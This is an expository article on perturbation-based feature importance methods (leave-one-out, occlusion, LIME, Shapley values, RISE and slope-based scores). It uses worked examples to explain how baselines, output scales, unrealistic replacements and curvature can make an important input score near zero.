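# Perturbation-based feature importance: how it ranks inputs and when a small prediction change hides an important one

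## What a perturbation score measures

Perturbation-based feature importance techniques explain a model by changing one or more of its inputs, running it again and measuring how far the output moves. They rank inputs from the largest change to the smallest, and most readers take those at the bottom to be unimportant. The techniques don't require access to the model's internals, so they work on neural networks, ensembles of decision trees and river basin simulations. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018), a survey of the field, describes the underlying question as which parts of the input "would most change its prediction" if the model could not see them.

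A model can depend heavily on an input and still return almost the same prediction after the particular change the analyst tried. The input then scores near zero and falls to the bottom of the ranking. Treating that score as proof that the input is irrelevant produces a false negative, because the model does use the input in the sense the reader cares about.

A perturbation score describes only the model. An input may affect predictions without causing anything in the world, and Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Position Paper* that the predictive model alone is not enough to determine whether an input is a cause.

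### Change an input, query the model again

The model is a function f that takes a list of inputs x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a number f(x), such as a price, a probability, or 1 for "approve" and 0 for "reject". Evaluating f on one list of inputs is a model query, and analysts measure the computation a method requires by counting its queries.

The model's response surface is its output as a function of all its inputs. With two inputs, the surface is like a landscape, where the inputs give a position on the ground and the output gives the height there. With fifty inputs, the surface can't be drawn, but querying the model still gives the height at a single point.

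A perturbation is a deliberate move from one point to another. In the simplest version the analyst holds every input but one at its value, replaces xᵢ by some other value v, and subtracts:

Δᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by v)

Nearly all methods start from this subtraction. They differ in how they choose v, how many differences they compute, and how they combine those differences into an importance score.

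In a hypothetical case, a lender's model receives an applicant's income and age. It ignores age and outputs 1 (approve) for any income above 40,000 and 0 (reject) otherwise. An applicant earns 60,000, so the model approves her. When an analyst cuts her income by a tenth, to 54,000, the model still approves her, so the difference in output is 0. When he cuts it to 38,000, the model rejects her, so the difference is 1. He then restores her income and changes her age from 45 to 30, and the difference is again 0.

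An analyst who tried only the ten per cent cut in income and the change of age would give both inputs a score of zero, even though income determines every decision the model makes and age has no effect.

The arithmetic is correct, but the replacement value determined the score. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021), in *The future of sensitivity analysis*, complain that modellers who compute sensitivities from small steps generally overlook the size of the step, although it can profoundly influence the results. Analysts can rarely avoid choosing a replacement value by deleting the input, because, as Du and colleagues observe, few models accept an input marked "unknown". So they substitute a reference value, such as zero or a grey pixel. This value, or the distribution of values used instead, is called the baseline.

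Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use a two-input example to show how much scores can depend on the baseline. Their model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, and its prediction at (1, 1) is 1. Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input, gives each input a score of 1/2 when the baseline is (0, 0). With a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1, although the model and the prediction are the same. Because x₁ already equals its baseline value, the method never changes it, so its score of 0 doesn't show how the prediction would respond if x₁ did change. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they want studies to report the baseline alongside the scores.

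### Four claims that one small number might support

A score can concern one prediction or many. Local scores concern a single prediction, such as the decision on the applicant with 60,000. Global scores average over many inputs, such as everyone who applied last year. Locality in this sense has nothing to do with the size of the change: the cut from 60,000 to 38,000 is a large perturbation and still gives a local score. (Engineers often use "local" more narrowly, for small steps around one reference point.)

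When someone points to a small prediction change and calls an input unimportant, they may be making any of these claims:

1. This change had no effect here. For this applicant and this replacement value, f returned the same output.
2. No change to this input would matter here. For this applicant, f returns the same output whatever value the input takes within some stated range.
3. The input matters little on average. Over a stated population, and for a stated way of perturbing, the typical change in output is small.
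4. The model does not use the input. Whatever values the other inputs take, f returns the same output for every value of this one.

Cutting the applicant's income to 54,000 had no effect on the prediction, and two queries are enough to establish that. The single query at 38,000 shows that other changes to income do matter. If the analyst had instead tried 54,000, then 50,000, then 45,000, he would have gotten three zeros and still not known whether some other change would matter, because he cannot see the rule and does not know where its threshold is.

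Whether the claim about averages is true depends on who applies, even when f stays the same. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 earn more than 40,000, and 30 of those 900 earn less than about 44,000. A ten per cent cut flips the decision only for those 30, so the average change is 0.03 and income looks like a minor input. If each applicant's income is instead replaced with one drawn at random from the same pool, the decision flips whenever the old and new incomes fall on opposite sides of 40,000. This happens with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, six times the earlier figure. For a lender whose applicants all earn more than 50,000, both averages are zero.

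The claim that the model does not use the input is true of age and false of income. It is by far the strongest of the four claims. If the model does not use an input, changing that input has no effect for anyone, so the other three claims follow. None of those three implies that the model does not use the input. In an example from hydrology by Razavi and colleagues, a snowmelt parameter has no influence on a river model in periods without snow but dominates the output in the melt season. A modeller studying a snow-free month could try every value of that parameter, get zero each time, and correctly conclude that no change matters there, even though the model uses the parameter.

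"Important" can therefore mean sensitive to one particular change, able to alter one particular prediction, influential in the typical case, or present in the function at all. Whether a near-zero score is a false negative depends on which meaning the reader has in mind. Zero is the right answer if the lender wants to know whether a ten per cent error on a payslip could have altered the decision for the applicant with an income of 60,000, but it is badly misleading if the applicant wants to know whether her income had anything to do with her approval.

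Importance can also mean how much an input helps the model predict the real outcome, which people confuse with how far the model's output responds to that input. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) separates the two, which coincide when the outcome to predict is the model's own output and errors are squared, but differ in general. Permutation importance measures how much an input helps prediction, by shuffling its values across a test set and recording the loss of accuracy. Suppose that income decides every loan in the lender's pool of 1,000, but repayment turns out to have nothing to do with income. Shuffling the incomes would flip about 18 per cent of the decisions but leave accuracy unchanged on average, so income's permutation importance would be near zero.

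Scholbeck and colleagues think no one can currently say which of these scores is correct. Machine learning has no definition of ground-truth feature importance, the method itself often determines what "importance" means, and scores from different methods often cannot be compared. That seems right, and it means we can call a ranking wrong only relative to a specific claim about what it shows.

### From field trials to neural networks

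The practice is much older than machine learning. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) starts in 1905, when the statistician Karl Pearson proposed an index for linking two variables with a nonlinear relationship. Ronald Fisher formalised the design of experiments in the 1920s and 1930s. Factorial designs, which vary several factors at several levels to show how they act together, became widely used in the 1950s. Response surface methodology, which engineers used to find the process settings that gave the best result, dates from the same decade. These experiments were costly, and they took place in noisy laboratories and fields. Computers removed the noise, since most simulations return the same output for the same inputs. In the 1970s and 1980s, sensitivity analysis took shape as the study of how a model's outputs depend on its inputs.

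Its simplest form is the one in the loan example: start from a reference point, move one input, put it back, and move the next. This one-at-a-time analysis can miss influential inputs, which Tarantola and colleagues list among its known risks. They quote Holling and Walters, who wrote in 1978 that reliable results require varying the parameters simultaneously. Global methods, which explore the whole input space, came later. Notable among them are Sobol' indices, which divide up the variance of the output. In a survey of 16,513 publications on sensitivity analysis, Tarantola and colleagues found that global methods still accounted for only about a fifth. They suspect that people are put off by the complexity of these methods and are comfortable with a familiar routine.

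According to Scholbeck and colleagues, machine learning researchers reinvented several techniques from sensitivity analysis largely on their own, including a close relative of the one-at-a-time method that they called ablation analysis. Neural networks were the exception, since researchers had long used the term "sensitivity analysis" for them. Saliency maps, for example, show how strongly a predicted class responds to the colour of each pixel. For other classifiers, Sarpong and Commey trace the explanation of single predictions to Štrumbelj and Kononenko and to a framework called Quantitative Input Influence. Štrumbelj and Kononenko divided the difference between a model's expected output and its actual prediction among the input values. The designers of Quantitative Input Influence separated the question about influence from the procedure for estimating it.

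A modeller can reasonably query a physical simulation almost anywhere in its input range, but a learned model is fitted only to the combinations of inputs that occurred in its training data. A perturbation can easily produce a combination that did not occur, and Scholbeck and colleagues note that the model's prediction there no longer reflects any process that generated the data. Such a prediction describes the function but may be of little interest to anyone who uses the model.

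Scholbeck and colleagues also say that sensitivity analysis has a practice that machine learning lacks. An analyst first chooses a "setting", which defines what importance means for the task, and then uses it to justify the method. A well-known example, *On the relative importance of input factors in mathematical models*, applies two settings to Level E, a computer code for assessing the safety of nuclear waste disposal. The first is to find the input that drives most of the variance in the output. The second is to find the smallest number of inputs that, once fixed, would reduce the variance by an amount agreed in advance. A ranking made for one purpose may not serve the other. Sensitivity analysts follow this practice less consistently than Scholbeck and colleagues' account suggests. Razavi and colleagues, most of whom work in sensitivity analysis, say that their field is still largely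 defined by its methods when it should be defined by its purposes.

### What people do with low scores

Modellers act on the bottom of the ranking at least as much as on the top. Razavi and colleagues describe screening as a dominant use of formal sensitivity analysis, in which modellers find the parameters without influence, fix them at some value, and calibrate the rest. This relies on the rule of thumb that only a few inputs have much effect on any given output. A variable is safe to drop only if its average effect stays small across all the conditions in which the model will run, including those missing from the test data. If a modeller fixes the snowmelt parameter because it had no influence in snow-free months, the model will be unable to reproduce the river's flow in spring.

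Du and colleagues list checking whether a model relies on gender or ethnic bias among the uses of explanations. To clear a model of relying on a forbidden input, an auditor has to show that the model does not use it, or at least that no change to it would alter a decision for anyone the model will be used on. Suppose the law forbade the lender to consider income. An auditor who tested a ten per cent cut on an applicant with 60,000 would wrongly clear the model, as would one who tested the same cut on every applicant of the lender whose customers all earn more than 50,000.

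Low scores can also be used as evidence that a model is faulty. Du and colleagues describe an analysis of three question-answering models whose attribution heatmaps suggested that the models often ignored important parts of the question and relied on irrelevant words. The analysts blamed inadequate training data. If some of those low scores were false negatives, perhaps because a neighbouring word carried the same information, a developer who tried to improve the data would be fixing a fault that the model did not have.

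Explanations are also simplified for the people who receive them. Du and colleagues recommend keeping them short, and for a refused mortgage they suggest giving the top two reasons, such as a poor credit history and a low ratio of income to debt. The applicant doesn't see the lower-ranked inputs, so she will reasonably assume that changing one of them would not have helped her. But a small perturbation at one point is weak evidence that no change to that input would have affected her result.

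## How local methods turn output changes into a ranking

Any method that explains a single prediction must specify how to remove an input, which output to record, and how to combine the recorded outputs into one score per input. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, sort 26 published methods by these three choices and find that some differ in only one choice. The choices are independent, and different combinations can rank the inputs of the same prediction differently.

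A small model shows how much this matters. It has three inputs:

f(a, b, c) = 3a + b + 2bc

In the case to explain, all three inputs equal 1 and the output is 6. The baseline is zero for every input, and there the output is 0. An analyst can keep any set of inputs at 1 and replace the rest by zero, which makes eight possible queries:

| Inputs kept at 1 | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
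|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The model uses all three inputs. The term 2bc is an interaction, meaning the effect of c depends on b. Raising c from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the output when b is 1 and nothing when b is 0.

### Slopes and small steps

The smallest perturbation is a nudge. The analyst holds the other inputs fixed, moves xᵢ by a small step h, and divides the change in the output by the step:

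[f(x with xᵢ + h in place of xᵢ) − f(x)] / h

As h shrinks, this finite difference approaches the partial derivative, the slope of the response surface in the direction of xᵢ. At (1, 1, 1) the slopes are 3 for a, 1 + 2c = 3 for b, and 2b = 2 for c. The analyst ranks the inputs by the size of their slopes, without using a baseline.

One backward pass through a neural network computes all the slopes. The saliency maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) consist of these slopes, one for each pixel of an image. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) explains that the slopes give a ranking because, near the image I₀, the class score is roughly w·I plus a constant, where w holds the slopes at I₀. Each pixel's weight can therefore serve as its importance score. Further from I₀, the approximation may fail.

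A slope also depends on the unit of its input. If a lender's model produced a smooth score, the score's slope per pound of income would be a thousandth of its slope per thousand pounds, so the choice of unit could move income from the top of the ranking to the bottom. This problem affects inputs with different units, such as income and age, but not pixels, which share a unit.

Multiplying each slope by the input's distance from a baseline cancels the input's units. A common version, gradient × input, multiplies the slope by the input itself. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that this amounts to using a baseline of zero. They show how it can go wrong with a network unit that outputs 0 until its input x passes 10, and x − 10 after that. At x = 10.1 the slope is 1, so gradient × input gives a score of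 10.1, although the unit's output is only 0.1. Subtracting the output at the baseline from the output at x = 10.1 gives the correct score, 0.1. Their method, DeepLIFT, uses such differences from a baseline, and its ratio of output change to input change approaches the slope as the input nears the baseline.

### Leaving one input out

Leave-one-out computes the difference Δᵢ by replacing one input with its baseline value and keeping the others at their present values. In the example, the output falls from 6 to 3 without a, to 3 without b, and to 4 without c, so the scores are 3, 3 and 2. These match the slopes because the function is linear in each input separately; if it curved along any input, they would differ. The scores add up to 8, although the output rose by only 6 from the baseline, because removing either b or c eliminates the 2 points from their interaction, so those points are counted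 twice.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to photographs to test whether an image classifier locates the object or relies on its surroundings. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square, recorded the output, and repeated this with the square at other positions. When the square hid the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply.

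They also recorded activity inside the network, which could give a different ranking. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the final classification was most sensitive to the wheel. A ranking based only on the internal feature would have put the text first.

Occlusion ranks positions of the square, so its result depends on the size of the square, the step between positions and the fill. Fleuret, in *Visualizing the processing in the input*, moves a 32 × 32 square two pixels at a time and fills it with the mean pixel value. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the square with random pixels. Important regions have high values on Fleuret's maps, which plot the drop in the class score, but low values on Zeiler and Fergus's maps,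 which plot the probability that remained.

Leave-one-out starts from the complete input. An analyst could equally start from the baseline and switch on one input at a time, with the others held at zero. In the example, this gives scores of 3 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c. The score for c falls from 2 to 0, although the model, prediction and baseline are unchanged, because c affects the output only through the term 2bc, which is zero whenever b is zero. Whether c looks irrelevant therefore depends on whether the analyst starts from the complete input or the baseline.

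In *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, Gu and Tresp (2019) give the classifier one patch alone, enlarged to full size. They subtract that output from the original prediction and share the difference equally among the missing patches. The same arithmetic applied to the example gives scores of 5.5, 4.5 and 4, the last for c. An input that the model did not use at all would get the same substantial-looking score as c, because neither produces any output alone.

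### Averaging over replacement values

Any single baseline value is somewhat arbitrary. Prediction difference analysis replaces the input by many values in turn and averages the predictions. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, adapted it to images from earlier work by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. For a class C and an input xᵢ, the average is

p(C | x without xᵢ) = Σᵥ p(xᵢ = v | the other inputs) × p(C | x with xᵢ = v)

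The other inputs keep their values. The score is the fall in the base-2 logarithm of the odds, where odds means p/(1 − p):

WEᵢ = log₂ odds(C | x) − log₂ odds(C | x without xᵢ)

This "weight of evidence" is positive when the input supports the class and negative when it counts against it.

Suppose the lender's 1,000 applicants, 900 of them above the threshold, are also the model's training data. For the applicant with 60,000, the probability of approval is 1. When her income is replaced by draws from the pool, the probability averages 0.9, so the plain difference is only 0.1. An event with probability 1 has infinite odds, so Zintgraf and colleagues first adjust every probability p to (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training cases (here 1,000) and K is the number of classes (here 2). The two probabilities become 1001/1002 and 901/1002, which gives income a score of about 6.8 bits.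 Age scores zero.

For an image, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Choose a small patch, typically 10 × 10 pixels, and a larger patch of 14 × 14 around it.
2. Draw ten replacements for the small patch from a statistical model of how patches look given their surroundings, and query the classifier on each.
3. Average the class probabilities and compute the weight of evidence.
4. Credit that score to every pixel in the patch, move the patch, and finally divide each pixel's total by the number of patches that contained it.

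The source of the replacement values visibly changes the maps. Zintgraf and colleagues compared values sampled to fit the surrounding pixels with values taken from the same position in other images, regardless of the surroundings. The first method produced maps that concentrated more closely on the object. Under that method, though, a pixel scores high only if it affects the prediction and is hard to predict from its neighbours. A pixel that the classifier relies on can therefore score low because its neighbours predict it well. Zintgraf and colleagues nevertheless read a small prediction difference as a sign that the feature "was not important for the decision", which is more than their definition supports.

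Averaging also lowers the scores. If the replacement for each input of f is 0 or 1 with equal probability, half of the draws leave the input unchanged, and the leave-one-out scores fall to 1.5, 1.5 and 1.

### LIME: a regression on random masks

The methods so far change one input or one patch at a time. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, changes many at once and separates their effects afterwards by regression. It begins by dividing the input into components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the super-pixels of an image, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A mask z′ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which components stay. LIME draws random masks, deletes the missing words or greys out the missing super-pixels, and queries the model on each result z. It then fits a linear model

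g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + w_d z′_d

by choosing the weights that minimise

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D is the distance from the original input, so masks that remove less get more weight, and the width σ sets how quickly that weight falls as D grows. Only the original input, to which all the masks apply, is fixed. The coefficients w are the scores, and users treat inputs with large coefficients as important. However, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the fitting process itself adds uncertainty.

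Weighting the example's eight possible masks equally gives a, b and c coefficients of 3, 2 and 1. Dividing a mask's weight by four for each missing input gives 3, 2.6 and 1.6. As the weighting narrows further, the coefficients approach the leave-one-out scores of 3, 3 and 2. An analyst can therefore move c's coefficient anywhere between 1 and 2 by changing σ, without changing the model.

LIME can also produce a zero by design. To keep explanations short, Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K nonzero coefficients, select K components with a procedure called Lasso, and refit the model on those alone. With K = 2 and equal weights, the explanation of f keeps a and b, and c gets exactly zero. They set K to 10 when they explained an image classifier, so every super-pixel outside the selected ten got a zero, including any that narrowly missed selection.

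The choice of components limits what a mask can reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Greying out a super-pixel leaves the rest of the picture sepia, so the presence or absence of super-pixels cannot explain the prediction. LIME worked better on a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME put "Posting", "Host" and "Re" at the top of its ranking, although these words have no connection to either subject. An analyst can check a surprising word at the top of the ranking by deleting it.

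### Shapley values: an average over starting points

In the example, c is worth 2 if b is already present and 0 if it is not. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, average over both situations. Let v(S) be the output when the inputs in the set S keep their values and all others are absent. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

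where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, d is the number of inputs and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins S. The first is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i when all the inputs arrive in random order.

Three inputs can be added in six orders. Input a raises the prediction by 3 points in all of them. Input b raises it by 1 in the three orders where it comes before c and by 3 in the three where it comes after, so its average is 2. Input c adds 0 before b and 2 after it, so its average is 1. The scores 3, 2 and 1 add up to the 6 points between the baseline and the prediction, and b and c share their interaction equally.

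Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named this use of Shapley values SHAP and proved that no other scores of this additive form have all three of the following properties. Local accuracy means the scores and the baseline output add up to the prediction. Missingness means an input already absent from the case gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever other inputs are present, its score does not fall.

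They also found a link to LIME. A regression on masks recovers the Shapley values exactly if a mask with |z′| inputs present has the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, |z′|) × |z′| × (d − |z′|)]

where C(d, |z′|) is the number of masks of that size. In the example, all six partial masks get a weight of 1/3. The full and empty masks get infinite weight, which forces the fitted model to match the output at both ends. This method, Kernel SHAP, differs from LIME mainly in the weights. LIME's designers chose theirs by rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee show that the resulting scores can violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

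The theorem doesn't specify how to compute v(S), which requires giving the model some value for every absent input. Two analysts can both report exact Shapley values for the same prediction and disagree because they filled in the absent inputs differently.

### RISE: an average over the masks that keep a pixel

RISE also uses random masks but involves no regression. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel as the average output over all masks that leave it visible:

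S(pixel) = E[f(image × mask) | mask keeps the pixel]

In practice they draw N masks, query the model on each masked image, and estimate S by

S(pixel) ≈ [1 / (N × E[M])] × Σ f(image × Mₖ) × Mₖ(pixel)

where Mₖ(pixel) is the value of the k-th mask at that pixel and E[M] is its average value. Masking every pixel independently would need too many samples and might fool the classifier, because slight changes to pixels can shift its confidence a great deal. So Petsiuk and colleagues draw a small grid of ones and zeros, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image, and shift it by a random amount. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a neutral comparison for methods that look inside the network, with 4,000 masks drawn on an 8 × 8 grid.

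If each input of the example is kept with probability one half, the RISE scores are the averages of the relevant columns in the table of queries: 4 for a, 3.5 for b and 3 for c. An input that the model never used would score 2.5, the average over all eight masks. Unimportant pixels in a RISE map therefore have scores close to the average output rather than to zero.

| Method | What stays fixed | What replaces an input | What the method ranks | Scores for a, b, c |
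|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at (1, 1, 1) | All other inputs | A value a tiny step away | Change in output per unit of input | 3, 3, 2 |
| Leave-one-out, occlusion | All other inputs, at present values | One baseline value | Fall in output | 3, 3, 2 |
| Switching on alone | All other inputs, at baseline | The present value replaces the baseline | Rise in output | 3, 1, 0 |
| Prediction difference analysis | All other inputs, at present values | Draws from a distribution | Fall in the average output, usually in log-odds | 1.5, 1.5, 1 (plain difference; 0 and 1 equally likely) |
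| LIME | Only the original input | Grey, a deleted word or random draws | Regression coefficient | 3, 2, 1 (equal weights) |
| Shapley values | Each set of other inputs in turn | A baseline or draws | Average change on joining | 3, 2, 1 |
| RISE | One pixel kept, the rest random | Zero | Average output when kept | 4, 3.5, 3 (unused input: 2.5) |

### When the baseline equals the present value

An input that already equals its baseline scores zero, as x₁ did in the two-input example from Sarpong and Commey. Similarly, a black region of an image scores zero when it is covered with a black patch.

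For Shapley values with a single fixed baseline, the missingness property guarantees this zero. Averages are not immune either. For a linear model whose inputs vary independently, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP score of input i is

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − the average of xᵢ)

An applicant with exactly average income gets a score of zero for income, however heavily the model weights it. That score is correct as a measure of how she differs from the average applicant, but it would mislead her if she wanted to know whether a higher income would help.

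Shrikumar and colleagues advise analysts to ask what they want to measure differences against, and to consider several references. For handwritten digits they use an image of zeros, since the background is black. This gives every blank pixel a score of zero, even though blank pixels can matter. For example, the open top of a 4 helps distinguish it from a 9. For DNA sequences they use either the background frequencies of the four letters or several shuffled copies of the sequence.

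Analysts can also choose a baseline without noticing. Image pipelines often subtract an average colour from each picture before the network receives it. Multiplying the picture by a mask before this step makes the hidden pixels black, while doing so afterwards gives them the average colour. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) notes that RISE implicitly uses zero as its baseline when it applies the mask to the preprocessed image.

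LIME's default for tables mostly avoids the problem. Covert and colleagues describe how it replaces a category with a different category, and a number with one from a different part of its range, so a removed input always changes. In other methods, a simple check is to repeat the measurement with a second baseline far from the first. A zero score under both a black patch and a white one is slightly stronger evidence that a region is unimportant than a zero under one patch alone.

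### When the output scale compresses the effect

Many classifiers compute an unbounded score, the logit, and convert it to a probability. With two classes, the conversion is p = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). If removing an input lowers the logit from 12 to 9, the probability falls from 0.999994 to 0.999877, a change of about 0.0001, and both values round to 1.000. The odds fall from about 163,000:1 to about 8,100:1. If the logit instead fell from 1.5 to −1.5, also a drop of three, the probability would fall from 0.82 to 0.18.

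The output scale can reverse a ranking as well as shrink the changes it is based on. Suppose removing one input lowers the logit from 12 to 9, while removing another raises it from 12 to 20. The second input ranks first by the size of the logit change, which is 8 compared with 3. It ranks second by the change in probability, because the probability was already so close to 1 that the rise adds only 0.000006.

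With several classes, the probabilities also depend on one another. Zintgraf and colleagues mapped the evidence for three kinds of elephant in one photograph. The maps based on class scores before conversion to probabilities looked alike, since similar features support every kind. The maps based on probabilities differed, and the ears were decisive. A region that raises the scores of all the competing classes equally has no effect on their relative probabilities. If those classes already hold nearly all the probability, the region can receive an importance score close to zero, even though the network relies on it to recognise that the animal is an elephant.

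Probabilities are better for judging whether the current decision is at risk, while logits or log-odds are better for judging whether the model uses an input. A fall in probability from 0.999994 to 0.999877, for example, does not put the decision at risk. An analyst who sees only probabilities can still compute log-odds if the system reports enough decimal places. Changing the scale does not always reveal a large change in output, however. When Gu and Tresp repeated their tests on raw class scores, removing part of an image could still leave the output of some networks, such as Inception_V3 and ResNet, almost unchanged.

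### When only the predicted label is on record

A class label shows a change in the model's output only when the class changes. Suppose the example model reports only whether f exceeds 2.5. Removing a, b or c leaves f at 3, 3 or 4 respectively, so the answer is "yes" every time. Leave-one-out therefore scores all three inputs 0, even though the decision depends on all of them.

Zeiler and Fergus mapped both outputs for their image of a Pomeranian. The most probable label is "Pomeranian" for most positions of the grey square, but it changes to "tennis ball" when the square hides the dog's face but not the ball beside it. The probability map shows differences between positions that share the same label.

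Ribeiro and colleagues allow LIME to use either a probability or a yes-or-no indicator. The indicator distorts the results less in LIME than in leave-one-out, because masks that remove several inputs are more likely to push the output across the threshold. Shapley values also account for removing several inputs together, so for the yes-or-no version of f they are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If a system returns only labels, an analyst who changes one input at a time should expect zeros wherever the model is far from the threshold.

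### When the replacement creates an unrealistic case

A perturbed input, such as a photograph with a grey square in it, may be unlike anything in the training data, and a score can depend entirely on the model's output for that input.

Suppose that, in the example, b and c were equal in every training case, both 0 or both 1. Then a second model, f*(a, b, c) = 3a + 3b, would give the same prediction as f for every case like those in the data. Leave-one-out gives c a score of 2 under f and 0 under f*. The scores differ only because the method queries the models at (1, 1, 0), a combination that never occurs. Each score is correct for its function, but neither measures the models' behaviour on real cases, which is identical.

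An analyst who wants only realistic replacements could draw c from the cases in which b is 1. c is always 1 in those cases, so it scores zero under both models. This avoids the impossible query but hides the fact that f uses c.

Researchers disagree about which kind of draw to prefer. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with realistic draws but, because these are hard to compute, approximate them with independent draws, which ignore the other inputs. Covert and colleagues argue that only the realistic version agrees with the standard rules of probability. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent draws in almost all uses, because using realistic ones confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that independent draws evaluate the model at points that never occur in the data. Independent draws are safer for learning whether the function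 uses an input, since realistic draws can make an input it needs look unimportant. Realistic draws are better for claims about cases that actually arise.

In images, a replacement can add evidence as well as remove it. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon. The recorded change is then the evidence lost minus the evidence gained, and the two can cancel. Blurring adds fewer false edges but may remove too little. Covert and colleagues note that a large, smooth object such as a mountain is still recognizable after blurring, and Petsiuk and colleagues observe that good classifiers can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. In both cases the region scores low because the classifier can still recover the information in it.

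## Curvature: when a small change at one point misses a large effect

An input can score near zero because the response surface is flat at the point where the analyst measured it, even with a sensible baseline, a suitable output scale and a realistic replacement. Methods that use slopes or small steps are the most prone to this problem because they estimate the effect of a large change by scaling up the effect of a small one, which is correct only where the surface is linear.

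### What the slope leaves out

Start with a single input x and change it by δ. Write f′ for the slope and f″ for the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The total change in the output is the sum of all the slopes along the way:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀^δ f′(x + t) dt

A slope-based score replaces every slope in this integral by the one at the start, f′(x), and so predicts a change of f′(x)δ. A better approximation lets the slope change at a constant rate, f′(x + t) ≈ f′(x) + f″(x)t. Integrating that gives the second-order Taylor expansion:

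f(x + δ) − f(x) = f′(x)δ + ½f″(x)δ² + remainder

The curvature can change too, which leaves a remainder. If the curvature changes by at most L per unit of distance, the remainder is at most L|δ|³/6.

With several inputs, the gradient ∇f (the list of slopes) takes the place of f′, and the Hessian H (the table of second derivatives) takes the place of f″:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∇f(x)·δ + ½δᵀHδ + remainder

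If only input i changes, δᵀHδ reduces to Hᵢᵢδᵢ², the curvature along that input times the square of the step. The off-diagonal entries of H, the mixed second derivatives, contribute only when two or more inputs change together.

Halving the step halves the slope term, divides the curvature term by four and divides the bound on the remainder by eight. If the slope is nonzero, the slope term therefore accounts for nearly all of the change in the prediction when the step is small enough. But someone who asks whether an input affected a prediction is usually asking about a large step.

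The function f(x) = x² has zero slope at x = 0, so x gets a score of zero there, although moving x to 3 changes the output by 9. The curvature term, ½ × 2 × δ² = δ² for a change of δ, accounts for the entire change in output. Points with zero slope are called stationary points, and they occur wherever a model has learned an optimum. For example, a model of crop yield may predict the highest yield at a moderate amount of rainfall. For a field that got exactly that amount, the slope for rainfall is zero, although drought or flood would ruin the crop.

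Analysts often estimate a slope from a step in each direction, [f(x + h) − f(x − h)]/(2h), because this is usually more accurate than a step in one direction. For f(x) = x² at zero, it is less informative than a one-sided step because f(h) − f(−h) is zero for every h, even if h is 1,000. The analyst can still detect the effect by comparing each of the two outputs with the starting value, since f(h) − f(0) and f(−h) − f(0) are both h².

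The other common case is saturation, where the output has levelled off. Take f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1, where the output is 0.993 and the slope is about 0.034. A 10 per cent cut in x lowers the output by only 0.004, but setting x to 0 lowers it by the full 0.993.

| x moves from 1 to | Actual fall in output | Fall predicted by the slope | Fall predicted by slope and curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
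| 0.9 | 0.0044 | 0.0034 | 0.0042 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| 0.2 | 0.361 | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| 0 | 0.993 | 0.034 | 0.118 |

Adding the curvature term removes most of the error for the 10 per cent cut. For the move to zero, it raises the predicted fall from 0.034 to 0.118, still less than an eighth of the true fall. The estimate improves slowly with further terms, and it takes eight terms to account for 90 per cent of the fall.

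For some functions, including the curvature doesn't help. The function x⁴ has zero slope and zero curvature at 0, and its whole effect is in the fourth-order term of the expansion. The lender's approval rule is flat on both sides of its threshold at 40,000, so every derivative at an income of 60,000 is zero. Adding more terms would not reveal the drop at the threshold, because derivatives at a point describe the function near that point.

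### Larger steps and whole response curves

The most direct remedy is a larger step. In the saturated example, querying the model at x = 1 and x = 0 gives the full difference of 0.993. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) say that DeepLIFT avoids the problem that flat regions cause for slopes because it uses differences from a baseline. They are less confident about LIME because the neighbourhood it samples may not extend beyond the flat region.

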